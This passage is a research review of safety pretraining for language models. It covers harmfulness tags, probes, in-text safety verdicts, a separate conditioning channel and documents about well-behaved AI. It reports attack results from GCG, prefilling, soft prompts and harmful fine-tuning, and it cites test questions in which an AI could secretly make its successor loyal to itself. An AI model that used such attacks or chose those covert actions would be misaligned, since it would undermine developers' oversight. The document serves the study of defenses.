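In most studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes work best in the middle layers, though researchers have no settled explanation for this. In one model with 28 layers, for example, probes for traits such as truthfulness and refusal peaked at layer 15. Sam and colleagues found the clearest separation in the last layer, as the output-vector argument predicts, but they looked at only three layers, so the true peak could be between them. They also describe the last-layer result as a feature of their models in general. If the untagged models show it too, the tag can't be the reason.

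The tag also helps only with the kinds of harm the scorers flagged. For kinds they missed, the tag's direction would point the wrong way. Sam and colleagues note that their definition of harm is general, and that more specific dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, would probably need additional work.

Probes often fail on unfamiliar text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. They were more than 98% accurate on the kind of data they had trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Sam and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of web page, so it is unknown whether the tagged models' advantage would carry over to chat requests, which developers most need to check.

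### Almost the same labels twice

The most serious weakness of the probe experiment is that the probe labels and the tags come from nearly the same source. GPT-4o-mini scored the probe pages with the rubric that Maini and colleagues wrote. The two tools used to identify unsafe pages for tagging either used that rubric or were trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. The tagged models therefore practiced predicting something very close to the probe labels over hundreds of billions of training tokens.

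The labels are not identical, because the cheaper tools raised many false alarms. If the tags followed the higher of the two tools' scores, then in the held-out sample they would have marked 431 of the 453 pages that GPT-4o-mini considered harmful (95%) and 671 of the 2,548 that it considered harmless (26%). For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC is the average of the share of harmful texts it marks and the share of harmless texts it leaves alone. A signal that matched the tags exactly would thus have an AUC of

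$$\frac{0.95 + (1 - 0.26)}{2} \approx 0.84$$

A probe can do better than that because it is trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels and can use everything else in the activations. But it partly measures how closely a model has learned the rubric, which counts casual mentions of alcohol and amateur legal advice as unsafe.

An untagged model might represent harm just as clearly but divide it up differently, for example into hostility and illegality. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" were 99% accurate. A fairer comparison of tagged and untagged models would also use labels from people or from a different definition of harm.

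### The safest starting point depends on decoding

If better separation made models safer, the models that started at 0% should have had the lowest attack success rates throughout. Sam and colleagues measured these rates with ordinary sampling, which picks at random among the ten likeliest next tokens, and with SafeBeam, which uses the tag to drop risky continuations. The safest starting points were:

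| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model with the best probe results was the safest only with SafeBeam, and only when the prompts didn't come from GCG, the automated attack from the previous section. For ordinary sampling after the training on mathematics, Sam and colleagues give slightly different recommendations. Their abstract favours starting safety interventions 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining, while their conclusion favours 0% or 20%. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

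The output formula may be one reason why a clear harm signal helps SafeBeam more than ordinary sampling. Suppose the model recognises a harmful passage and raises the tag's probability from almost nothing to 5%. If nothing else changes, the other probabilities all shrink by the same factor, so a refusal and a helpful answer to a harmful request stay exactly as likely relative to each other. SafeBeam acts on the tag's probability, whereas ordinary sampling mostly ignores it. With ordinary sampling, harm could therefore be perfectly readable in the last layer and still make almost no difference to what the model writes, unless the layers that choose the words use the same information.

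This doesn't explain why the later starts were safer under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that learning from general, safe text first may make the later safety training more durable. But a later start also means less safety data. The 0% model had it in the mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. An early start also gives the tagged models more practice at writing raw harmful text, since the tags go into the original pages. If that practice made the 0% model less safe without SafeBeam, the best starting point would be the one that gives the best amount of tagged text. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold the amounts constant, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

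With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted GCG attacks significantly better than the models at either extreme. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the results have no error bands, and some of the difference could be chance.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. From the earliest start to the latest, the models averaged 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1% on seven standard tests. The advantage of the earliest start comes entirely from two tests. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, they fell steadily from 7.4% to 4.9%. On the other five tests, the models with the earliest (0%) and latest (100%) starts averaged 48.1% and 48.4%. The TriviaQA gap may exist because the rephrased pages contain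 facts that the safe pages lack, and models that started earlier trained on more of the rephrased pages.

With SafeBeam, the models that started earlier refused slightly more of the ordinary requests in Alpaca, but the answers they did give were more often helpful. Sam and colleagues think these models had learned to associate the tag more closely with unsafe text, so the continuations SafeBeam kept were better.

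### Recognising harm and acting on it

Better probe results show that a model has formed a clearer representation of harm, but not that it uses this representation to produce its answers. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse these two claims, and Sam and colleagues tested only the first. SafeBeam shows that the tag's probability is useful, but in that case the software, not the model, uses it.

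Zhao and colleagues tested the use of such a representation in ordinary chat models. They had found that a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction mostly group by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, they mostly group by whether the model will refuse. To find out whether harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so it had to agree when it recognised harm, and "No", which usually signals refusal, meant that the request was harmless.

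Shifting the activations for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 begin to answer "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left its answer as "No". So the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement, while the refusal direction mostly changed its tendency to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness direction to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It flags a request if the activations are closer to those of typical harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. It caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, compared with 45.5% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content. On Llama 3 the advantage was smaller (59.3% against 37.3%), and on Qwen2 it did slightly worse (54.6% against 59.4%). So a readable harm signal can be useful even when the model doesn't act on it. This may be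 the strongest practical argument for tagged pretraining, since a tag offers such a signal without a separate probe.

Refusals may depend on different things in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked how moral concepts and refusal develop in OLMo-3-7B, using published checkpoints from pretraining and post-training. Directions representing moral content were close to their final pretrained form early in pretraining (a cosine similarity of 0.87 at step 1,000, rising to 0.999). Post-training then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model (a similarity of 0.155), so post-training seems to have built it mostly from scratch.

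To find out which moral information refusals depend on, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements and copied between one and 16 moral directions of the activation from one request to the other. Copying more directions raised the share of the full effect on the model's moral judgements from 5% to 66%. The effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect after three directions, close to what a single direction for harm achieved. OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

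In Llama 3.1, by contrast, the copied moral content carried over 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals apparently draw on moral content much more broadly. The evidence is thin, though. With 42 pairs, the gap between judgement and refusal in OLMo-3 could still be zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one of the tests, which leaves little refusal to explain.

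If refusals often depend on a single narrow harm signal, a tag might strengthen that signal by training the model to represent every kind of harm along one direction. Post-training would still have to connect refusal to it. There is no sign that it did in the results of Sam and colleagues, whose 0% models were not the safest under ordinary sampling after post-training. SafeLM's refusal dialogues might also cause a model to form a refusal direction during pretraining, which OLMo-3 largely did not. Nobody has repeated this analysis on a model pretrained with refusals.

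Attack success rates can't show this connection either, because they count every refusal as safe, whatever the reason for it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, scores recognition and refusal separately. One judge decides whether the answer shows that the model recognised the danger in an unsafe request, and another whether it withheld the help. This gives four outcomes:

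| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Missed the harm | Blind refusal | Deflection |

A blind refusal looks safe on an ordinary test, but it may come from a model that has learned only the form of a refusal. If tags improve a model's grasp of harm without affecting its decisions, Sam and colleagues' tagged models should show more informed compliance than their untagged ones. If the better grasp of harm also affects decisions, the tagged models should show more genuine refusals.

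## Does it matter where the label sits and how much it says?

Scattered harmfulness tags train a model to estimate harm, but in the training text the harmful writing simply carries on after each tag. The model gets no practice at stopping, which may be one reason why SafeLM's tags did little without SafeBeam. A label in a different position gives the model different practice, and researchers have tried four:

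| Position of the label | What the model practises | What generation requires |
|---|---|---|
| In front of a segment | Writing text that fits a given label | Someone has to supply the label |
| At random points in harmful text | Estimating whether the text so far is harmful | Software such as SafeBeam has to use the estimate |
| After every segment, as a verdict | Judging the segment, and stopping if it is harmful | The model has to keep writing verdicts |
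| In a channel separate from the text | Writing text that fits a signal, even if the earlier text points elsewhere | An extra network, plus a signal from the developer or from the model itself |

Verdicts and separate channels both made models much harder to manipulate through their prompts, but neither gave much protection against someone with access to the model's parameters. No study seems to have tested the same labels in all four positions with everything else equal, so the evidence on position alone is indirect.

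### Writing to a label or judging a text

A label $c$ and a segment $x$ have a joint probability that one can split in two ways:

$$p(c, x) = p(c)\,p(x \mid c) = p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Putting the label before the text trains the model to write text of a given kind, $p(x \mid c)$, while putting it after trains the model to recognise that kind of text, $p(c \mid x)$. In theory, one can be calculated from the other, as Keskar and colleagues did to rank the likely sources of a sentence. But this takes a separate run of the model for every label, which a chatbot doesn't do while it writes.

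The harmfulness tag also trains the model to recognize harmful text, but less precisely. Li and colleagues, who built MedSafetyWorld, point out that a randomly placed tag can come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark. If a web page is polite for two paragraphs and hostile in the third, the tags appear in all three.

The most careful comparison of front and back has nothing to do with safety. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with different labels in each position. They left the label out of the loss when it was in front and included it when it was behind, so that the model learned to predict it. These are the average scores on nine standard tests, on which a model without labels scored 46.7%:

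| Label | In front | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Subject and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Subject and format, free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The gains are at most one point, but scores rise slowly at this stage of training. Models with the web address or the two-digit quality score before the text matched the unlabelled model after only 60 billion tokens. The best labels placed after the text saved about 20 billion tokens.

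Labels placed before the text helped only when they were detailed. Among labels placed after the text, the three-level quality score did better than the two-digit one. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model that must predict an exact score concentrates too much on that task. Their probes support this, since the model with two-digit scores was slightly better at representing quality and worse at representing the subject. Labels in either position made such properties easier for the probes to read than in the unlabelled model. The probes were small three-layer networks, so these results don't show that the properties were linearly accessible.

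Differences this small need some caution, because adding five tokens that were identical for every document, and so uninformative, raised the average to 47.1%. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of that quality.

Prabhumoye and colleagues found that toxicity labels worked far better with two fixed values than with exact scores. This seems to conflict with the advantage of detailed labels, but Fan and colleagues tested their models without a label in the prompt, so they measured what the models had learned from the labels about text in general. Prabhumoye and colleagues used the label to control the output, and a strong contrast between two common labels is more useful for that.

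Large models have been trained with labels in front of documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes starting each example with a readable string that gives its type, language, domain and source. The loss includes this string early in training and excludes it later, on the assumption that the model has by then learned to use it. None of these fields records harm, but a developer could easily add one that does.

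### A verdict after every hundred words

In Safety Reflection Pretraining, Li and colleagues place a label after each short segment of text. Software splits each page into sentences and merges them into segments of up to 100 words. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model with 600 million parameters, classifies each segment, and the software inserts the verdict right after it. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" plus a category, such as violence. The end-of-text marker follows an unsafe verdict.

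If the first 100 words of the invented forum post about harassing a colleague only complain about meetings, a "safe" verdict follows them. If the next 100 words urge readers to send insults, an "unsafe" verdict and the end marker follow. The model learns to write the insults, since they are still in the training text, but it also learns that a text stops after such a passage.

With scattered tags, a borderline text can look safer the longer it goes on without a tag. Regular verdicts, including explicit "safe" ones, also avoid this problem because the model makes a new judgement after every segment.

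Li and colleagues formatted the post-training data the same way, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of each answer and further verdicts inside the answer. The model then writes its own verdicts at generation time, without special decoding. The protection is delayed because the model judges each segment only after writing it. In one example, a model under attack wrote a garbled first step of a guide to breaking into a car before its verdict ended the answer.

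Other researchers have added similar checks after pretraining. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) inserts a question into the model's output at fixed intervals, such as every 32 tokens, about whether the text so far is harmful. A small network predicts how many checks a given request needs, and the software deletes the checks from the final answer. *REFLECTOR* (2026) trains the model to check its own steps, first on examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. The examples are needed, it argues, because pretraining doesn't teach this skill, which is the gap Li and colleagues try to fill.

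### How much of the protection comes from pretraining?

Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without verdicts, and compared them with the public SafeLM. None of the post-trained models complied with more than a few direct harmful requests. The differences appeared under two standard attacks, GCG and prefilling. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied, according to GPT-5.4-mini. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests:

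| Model | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| SafeLM | 24.9% | 23.6% | 60.9% |
| Verdicts in pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Verdicts in post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Verdicts in both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Using verdicts only in post-training, with ordinary pretraining, achieved 82% to 89% of the total reduction in each column. Adding them to pretraining as well removed two fifths to four fifths of what was left.

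Before post-training, the attack success rate on the text-completion test for base models was 2.9% with verdicts in the pretraining data and 9.9% without. Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection after post-training, because ordinary chat data contains no verdicts and the model stopped writing them. So post-training can unintentionally erase a safety habit learned in pretraining if its data doesn't include that habit.

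The lead over SafeLM is weaker evidence about the effect of label position than it seems. SafeLM was trained on six times as much text and had different post-training, and the public version probably has no harmfulness tags. The labels also came from different sources. When Li and colleagues tested classifiers on chatbot answers, Qwen3Guard caught 91.3% of the unsafe ones and the classifier released with SafeLM caught 70.2%, although Maini and colleagues had designed the SafeLM classifier for web pages.

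The verdicts also made the models better at classifying answers. The model with verdicts in both phases caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the one with verdicts only in post-training, though its precision was slightly lower (94.9% against 97.8%). Its recall was nearly the same as Qwen3Guard's on the same benchmarks, so the model learned to match its teacher but shows no sign of surpassing it, whereas GPT-4 surpassed its weak teachers. Li and colleagues did not run this test on SafeLM.

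Adding verdicts hardly changed general ability. The model with verdicts averaged 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, against 47.6% for the standard model, and it gave slightly more helpful answers to everyday requests (96.0% against 93.7%). It also followed exact instructions about as well as the standard model, whereas SafeLM had been much worse at this. Verdicts therefore seem to avoid the excessive refusals that SafeLM learned from its refusal dialogues.

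### Spacing, length and cost

To see whether regular verdicts matter, Li and colleagues trained smaller models, with 360 million parameters, on 25 billion tokens with segments of different lengths:

| Maximum segment length | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4.4% | 0.7% | 21.2% |
| 200 words | 29.8% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| 300 words | 24.2% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
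| 1,000 words | 6.4% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

Segments of 100 words were best in every test, but longer segments showed no clear trend. The low rate for 1,000 words on DirectHarm4 is hard to explain if frequency is all that matters. Li and colleagues did not test segments shorter than 100 words, so even shorter ones might work better.

A longer label made the larger model safer against these attacks. In one variant, a 20-billion-parameter model added a hint of about 15 words to each verdict, describing what the next segment would contain. Compliance fell to 0.3% under prefilling and about 1% under GCG. The hints may make the verdicts harder to skip because they link consecutive segments, but Li and colleagues did not test hints without verdicts.

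Labelling the whole corpus may have taken several times as much computation as training the model. Li and colleagues report using about 3,200 GPU-hours to produce both verdicts and hints for 100 billion tokens with their optimised software. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly $10^{21}$ operations for a model of this size and 100 billion tokens. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 700 hours for that. This is only a rough estimate, and the large hint model probably accounts for most of the labelling computation. The computation needed for labelling doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained, so it would be a much smaller share of the total for a large model.

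Larger models may also need fewer labels. Verdicts in pretraining helped at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but models that learned verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size. Li and colleagues suggest that developers of large models could label only the last part of the corpus.

### When someone else controls the fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' main fine-tuning test assumes that a company offers fine-tuning as a service and never releases the model's parameters. The company mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and starts each answer with the token that opens a verdict. With both measures, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

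Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. The second rate is no better than those of the standard model and SafeLM, which both exceeded 75% after the same kind of training, even with the 30 extra examples. Longer labels did not help either, since the variant with hints complied with 33.5% of requests after mathematics training.

A customer's data contains no verdicts, so training on it teaches the model to answer without them, and then nothing stops a harmful answer. Li and colleagues report that the model can still refuse harmful requests as long as it writes verdicts. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that damaged models still produce a refusal signal but no longer act on it. Verdicts make the link between recognising harm and stopping explicit, but the link is still learned, and further training can remove it. It lasted longer under harmful fine-tuning when the model had learned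 it in both phases, at least with the company's two measures in place.

### Unsafe answers from safe text

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that even perfectly safe training text can teach a model unsafe behaviour. They show how this can happen using MedSafetyWorld, which has 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health effects. Software describes each link between them in hundreds of wordings, and only statements that go from a dangerous effect to its cause are forbidden.

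If a developer removes all of these, the model still reads that drug A lowers blood pressure and that lower blood pressure can come from drug A. It learns from many such pairs to reverse statements. It also reads that drug B leads to heart failure, which is a legitimate warning. If someone then asks what causes heart failure, the model can answer "drug B" without ever having seen the reversed statement. Post-training teaches it to refuse such questions, but it can still produce the answer if the refusal fails.

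The results for four versions of the training text were:

| Training text | Prefilling | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Forbidden statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Every mention of dangerous effects removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The model with verdicts scored 75.0% on permitted questions, avoiding the loss of about 20 points that came with removing every mention of dangerous effects. Unlike the larger models, these small ones needed verdicts in pretraining. With verdicts only in post-training, the rate under prefilling was 44.2%, worse than with no verdicts.

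Two features of this world make the method look better than it would on web data. The software that generates the text has a record of which effects are dangerous, so the labels can be error-free, unlike those from any classifier of web pages. The text also gives the model constant practice at reversing statements, which a web corpus does much less systematically. Real models may therefore draw such conclusions less reliably.

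The fine-tuning results are also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues describe the harmless data in two ways. In one place the questions give a safe effect and ask for a drug, and in another they give a pair of drugs and ask for an effect. If the questions gave the effect, fine-tuning trained the model on almost the same task as the forbidden one, which would make a rate of 43.2% less surprising.

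### A channel the text can't write to

Verdicts and control tokens are both part of the text, so anything a user writes enters the same stream and can outweigh the label or make the model less likely to produce one. Castillo and colleagues compare this to a computer system that doesn't separate instructions from data. Their model, Mancelle, receives its labels through a separate network, the encoder. The decoder, which writes the text, can read the encoder's output at every step but sends nothing back to it. A hostile passage can therefore change the text the decoder reads, but not the label.

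The labels also carry much more detail than "good" or "bad". Castillo and colleagues did not want to commit to a few labels before pretraining, because a developer who later needed a different one would have to repeat pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The autoencoder they used has 65,536 features and is for Gemma 3, a small open model from Google.

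Castillo and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to review the features and help reduce them to 16,261 consistent ones. They then merged features with similar meanings and kept the groups that best covered the corpus, which left 844 conditioning units covering 7,208 features. They ran each segment of about 256 tokens through Gemma separately to see which units it activated. During training, the encoder receives a random number of units for each segment, up to 48 active and up to 48 inactive.

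A model will learn to rely on the signal only if it helps to predict the text. Let $Y$ be the next segment, $C$ the text before it and $F$ the signal. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the segment is, and it is also the lowest loss any model can reach. The benefit of reading the signal is

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is what the signal reveals about the segment beyond what the earlier text already reveals. For a plain good-or-bad tag this is tiny. If 5% of segments are bad, the tag carries on average at most

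$$0.05 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

and less if the context already suggests the answer. Spread over a 256-token segment, that gives the model very little reason to trust the tag over the context. Hundreds of units can carry far more.

Castillo and colleagues made the signal even more useful by splicing the training text. They cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and attached a continuation from a different document, so that the earlier text is misleading and only the signal indicates what comes next. At these joins, the signal also lists units that the original continuation would have activated but the new one doesn't. In models with about 400 million parameters, splicing made the strongest steering 12.2% more effective with no loss of fluency.

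### How well the channel resists hostile prompts

Castillo and colleagues tested a version of Mancelle with 3 billion parameters on AxBench, where a method has to work a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. For example, when given the concept of loans and mortgages and asked about the price of Kobe beef, Mancelle explained the price in terms of asset valuation and credit risk. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

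They compared Mancelle with Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which had trained on about 20 times as many tokens, and with Pythia-2.8B, which had trained on a similar number. They then used three automated attacks to remove the concept from the answers. GEPA and an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning see only the answers, while soft prompts need the model's parameters:

| Model and source of steering | Concept | Fluency | Kept under GEPA | Concepts lost to the attacker model | Kept under soft prompts |
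|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, separate channel | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a steering prompt | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a list of units | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Mancelle's steering was about as strong as a good prompt to a more capable model, and far more robust. The two fine-tuned Pythia models are the most informative comparison, because they learned from the same steered conversations as Mancelle but received the concept through the prompt. One steered more strongly than Mancelle, but soft prompts removed most of the effect in both.

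However, the Pythia models had no labels in pretraining, and neither did the matched models of about 400 million parameters that Castillo and colleagues trained as a stricter control. The robustness could therefore come partly from early exposure to labels, or from splicing, rather than from the separate channel. Putting the same 844 units into the ordinary text stream from the start would show how much the separate channel contributes.

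The protection also extends only to the model's inputs. When Castillo and colleagues let the soft-prompt attack change more of the vectors that Mancelle attaches to each token, the model kept only 28% of its concept score. When they subtracted the concept's direction from the activations, they could remove 39% of the steering and keep the text fairly fluent. The same attack removed 10% to 65% of the steering from the other methods.

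For safety, a developer would mostly want to steer a model away from something. Reversing the signal for a concept did this well, but describing the concept's absence in words made the concept more prominent. Castillo and colleagues tested only harmless concepts, such as rental services and electrical circuits. It is an open question whether the channel can keep a model from complying with a harmful request, because compliance is a decision about how to answer, while the tested concepts were subjects an answer could mention.

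### What the channel costs

Half of Mancelle's layers are in its encoder, which doesn't generate text. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most tests (35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, for example). Castillo and colleagues attribute this to their small corpus, which they repeated nearly ten times during training.

Results from the smaller models suggest that repetition isn't the whole reason. The 400-million-parameter Mancelle scored 20.8% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. A control with the same decoder but no encoder scored 29.0%, although it was also trained on its corpus more than once. On the HumanEval programming problems, Mancelle scored 1.2% and the control scored 11.0%. The channel therefore seems to reduce general ability, at least in small models.

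Producing the labels took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, and the labelled corpus fills 2.7 terabytes. The share was that low only because the model trained on the same text more than once. For a corpus used only once, Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

When the developer doesn't set the signal, as in ordinary use, Mancelle predicts the units for the next segment from the text so far and writes accordingly. This brings back part of the original problem, because whoever writes the text can influence the signal indirectly, just as they can shift an ordinary model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect it to require access to the parameters. Their attacks all targeted concepts that the developer had set, so they did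 not measure how easily hostile text can change the signal when the model predicts it.

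## Does harmlessness learned in pretraining need less supervision later?

Li and colleagues found that verdicts in the pretraining text protected their models only if the post-training data also contained verdicts. Pretraining did not replace later supervision in that experiment, but it might still reduce how much a developer needs. If the elicitation claim is right, a safety-pretrained model should end up more harmless than a standard model, and stay that way through further training, when its later labels are the same as the standard model's or even when they are fewer or noisier.

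Published results are consistent with the idea that harmlessness learned in pretraining needs less supervision later, but most studies test this only indirectly. They usually compare models after a single post-training recipe, and by then the safety-pretrained model has seen far more safety data than the standard one.

### One amount of later supervision

Let $n$ be the number of safety examples a model gets in post-training. The claim is that, at least for small $n$,

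$$\text{ASR}_{\text{safety-pretrained}}(n) < \text{ASR}_{\text{standard}}(n)$$

Measuring how many labels safety pretraining saves would require testing models with and without it at several values of $n$, the number of safety labels used in post-training. Maini and colleagues, Sam and colleagues, Tice and colleagues and Shang and colleagues each gave all the models they compared the same safety post-training, which fixes $n$. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also uses identical post-training for every model. Its models have 3 billion parameters and are pretrained on 500 billion tokens of text, in which about 10% of the documents carry first-person reflections based on a written set of values. The reflections enter at different stages of pretraining or not at all.

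The fixed $n$ is also rather large, and in Maini and colleagues' tests it left little for pretraining to improve until the models had trained on mathematics. Any saving in labels would therefore show up either at a much smaller $n$ or in how long the refusals last.

*LoX* (2025) varied the amount of safety training for models with standard pretraining, then fine-tuned them further. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 33% with 22,500 safety examples and 15% with 65,600. Guo and colleagues also found that more safety examples made refusals last longer, though the effect was smaller. Neither study repeated the procedure on safety-pretrained models, so the comparison between the two kinds of pretraining is still missing.

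The closest evidence on noisy labels comes from Burns and colleagues, who found that extra training on unlabelled chatbot conversations made later training on weak labels more effective. They tested this on predicting which answer people prefer and did not measure harmlessness.

Related research on midtraining does vary the later training. Midtraining is a phase between ordinary pretraining and post-training in which developers add specially chosen documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) focuses on how midtraining interacts with post-training and tests whether its effects survive under realistic conditions. The earlier results it reviews are mixed. In one study, documents based on a written constitution improved a model's behaviour, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when developers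 then trained the model to reason. A third found that documents about the intended behaviour can change what a model learns from later fine-tuning examples, which is close to what the elicitation claim predicts.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

The largest controlled comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues), found that documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's choices far more than filtering did. Its test has 4,174 questions, each with a bad action that would be useful to a misbehaving AI. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, interviews and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blog posts or interviews, other models then wrote an average of about 2,800 documents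 in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. The 1,503 textbook questions had no documents written for them, so they test whether the improvement extends to other situations.

The improvement carried over, at least to questions of the same type. The base model with the good documents chose the bad action on 6% of the textbook questions, compared with 40% for the ordinary model and 22% for one trained on text without discussion of AI. Models trained instead on fiction with kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, improved far less. The team suggest that the main reason may be that the successful documents were more similar to the test questions. A rate of 45% or 40% is also close to the 50% that a model would get by choosing at random, so the ordinary model's score may partly reflect not knowing what an AI assistant should do.

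All the models then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. These are the percentages of bad choices on the article questions:

| Training text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with a prompt asking for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
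| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good documents in the final billion tokens only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

After post-training on the same labels, the model trained on good documents throughout was 22 points better than the ordinary one, as the claim requires. But the two kinds of training hardly reinforced each other. Post-training improved the ordinary model by about ten points and made the other four points worse.

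Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which were about deception and the pursuit of power, and the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests. Post-training therefore included few examples of the behaviour the test measured. That is a reason to train for this behaviour earlier, but the test doesn't show how the ordinary model would have done with a few thousand well-chosen examples of it in post-training.

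Other models in the same test suggest that ordinary training can be nearly as effective. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two open models of similar size trained without these documents, chose the bad action 17.3% and 15.2% of the time after their own post-training, close to the 13.2% of the best model in the table. With the prompt asking for harmlessness, OLMo-2's rate was 7.7%, slightly lower than the 9.3% for the model trained with good documents throughout. The OLMo models are much more capable (OLMo-3 scored 86% on GSM8K, against 35% for the team's ordinary model), so some of the reduction that the documents produced may occur without them in better models.

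The good documents also worked when added late. The model in the last row of the table received 500 million tokens of them, a tenth or less of what the model with good documents throughout received, and its result after post-training was only two points worse. A developer could train a finished base model this way. Spreading the same amount over midtraining gave a much worse result (24.2%), which is hard to explain. With only one model per condition, the gap may be variation between runs.

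To test durability, the researchers continued training the finished models on 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training. The benefit of the documents therefore lasted, but the ordinary model also did not move back towards its pretraining behaviour, so the test gives no evidence that behaviour from pretraining lasts longer than behaviour from post-training. The result also counts against the theory that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned first.

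The good documents gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning. The team trained their four main models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. This kind of training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, and it did so in all four models.

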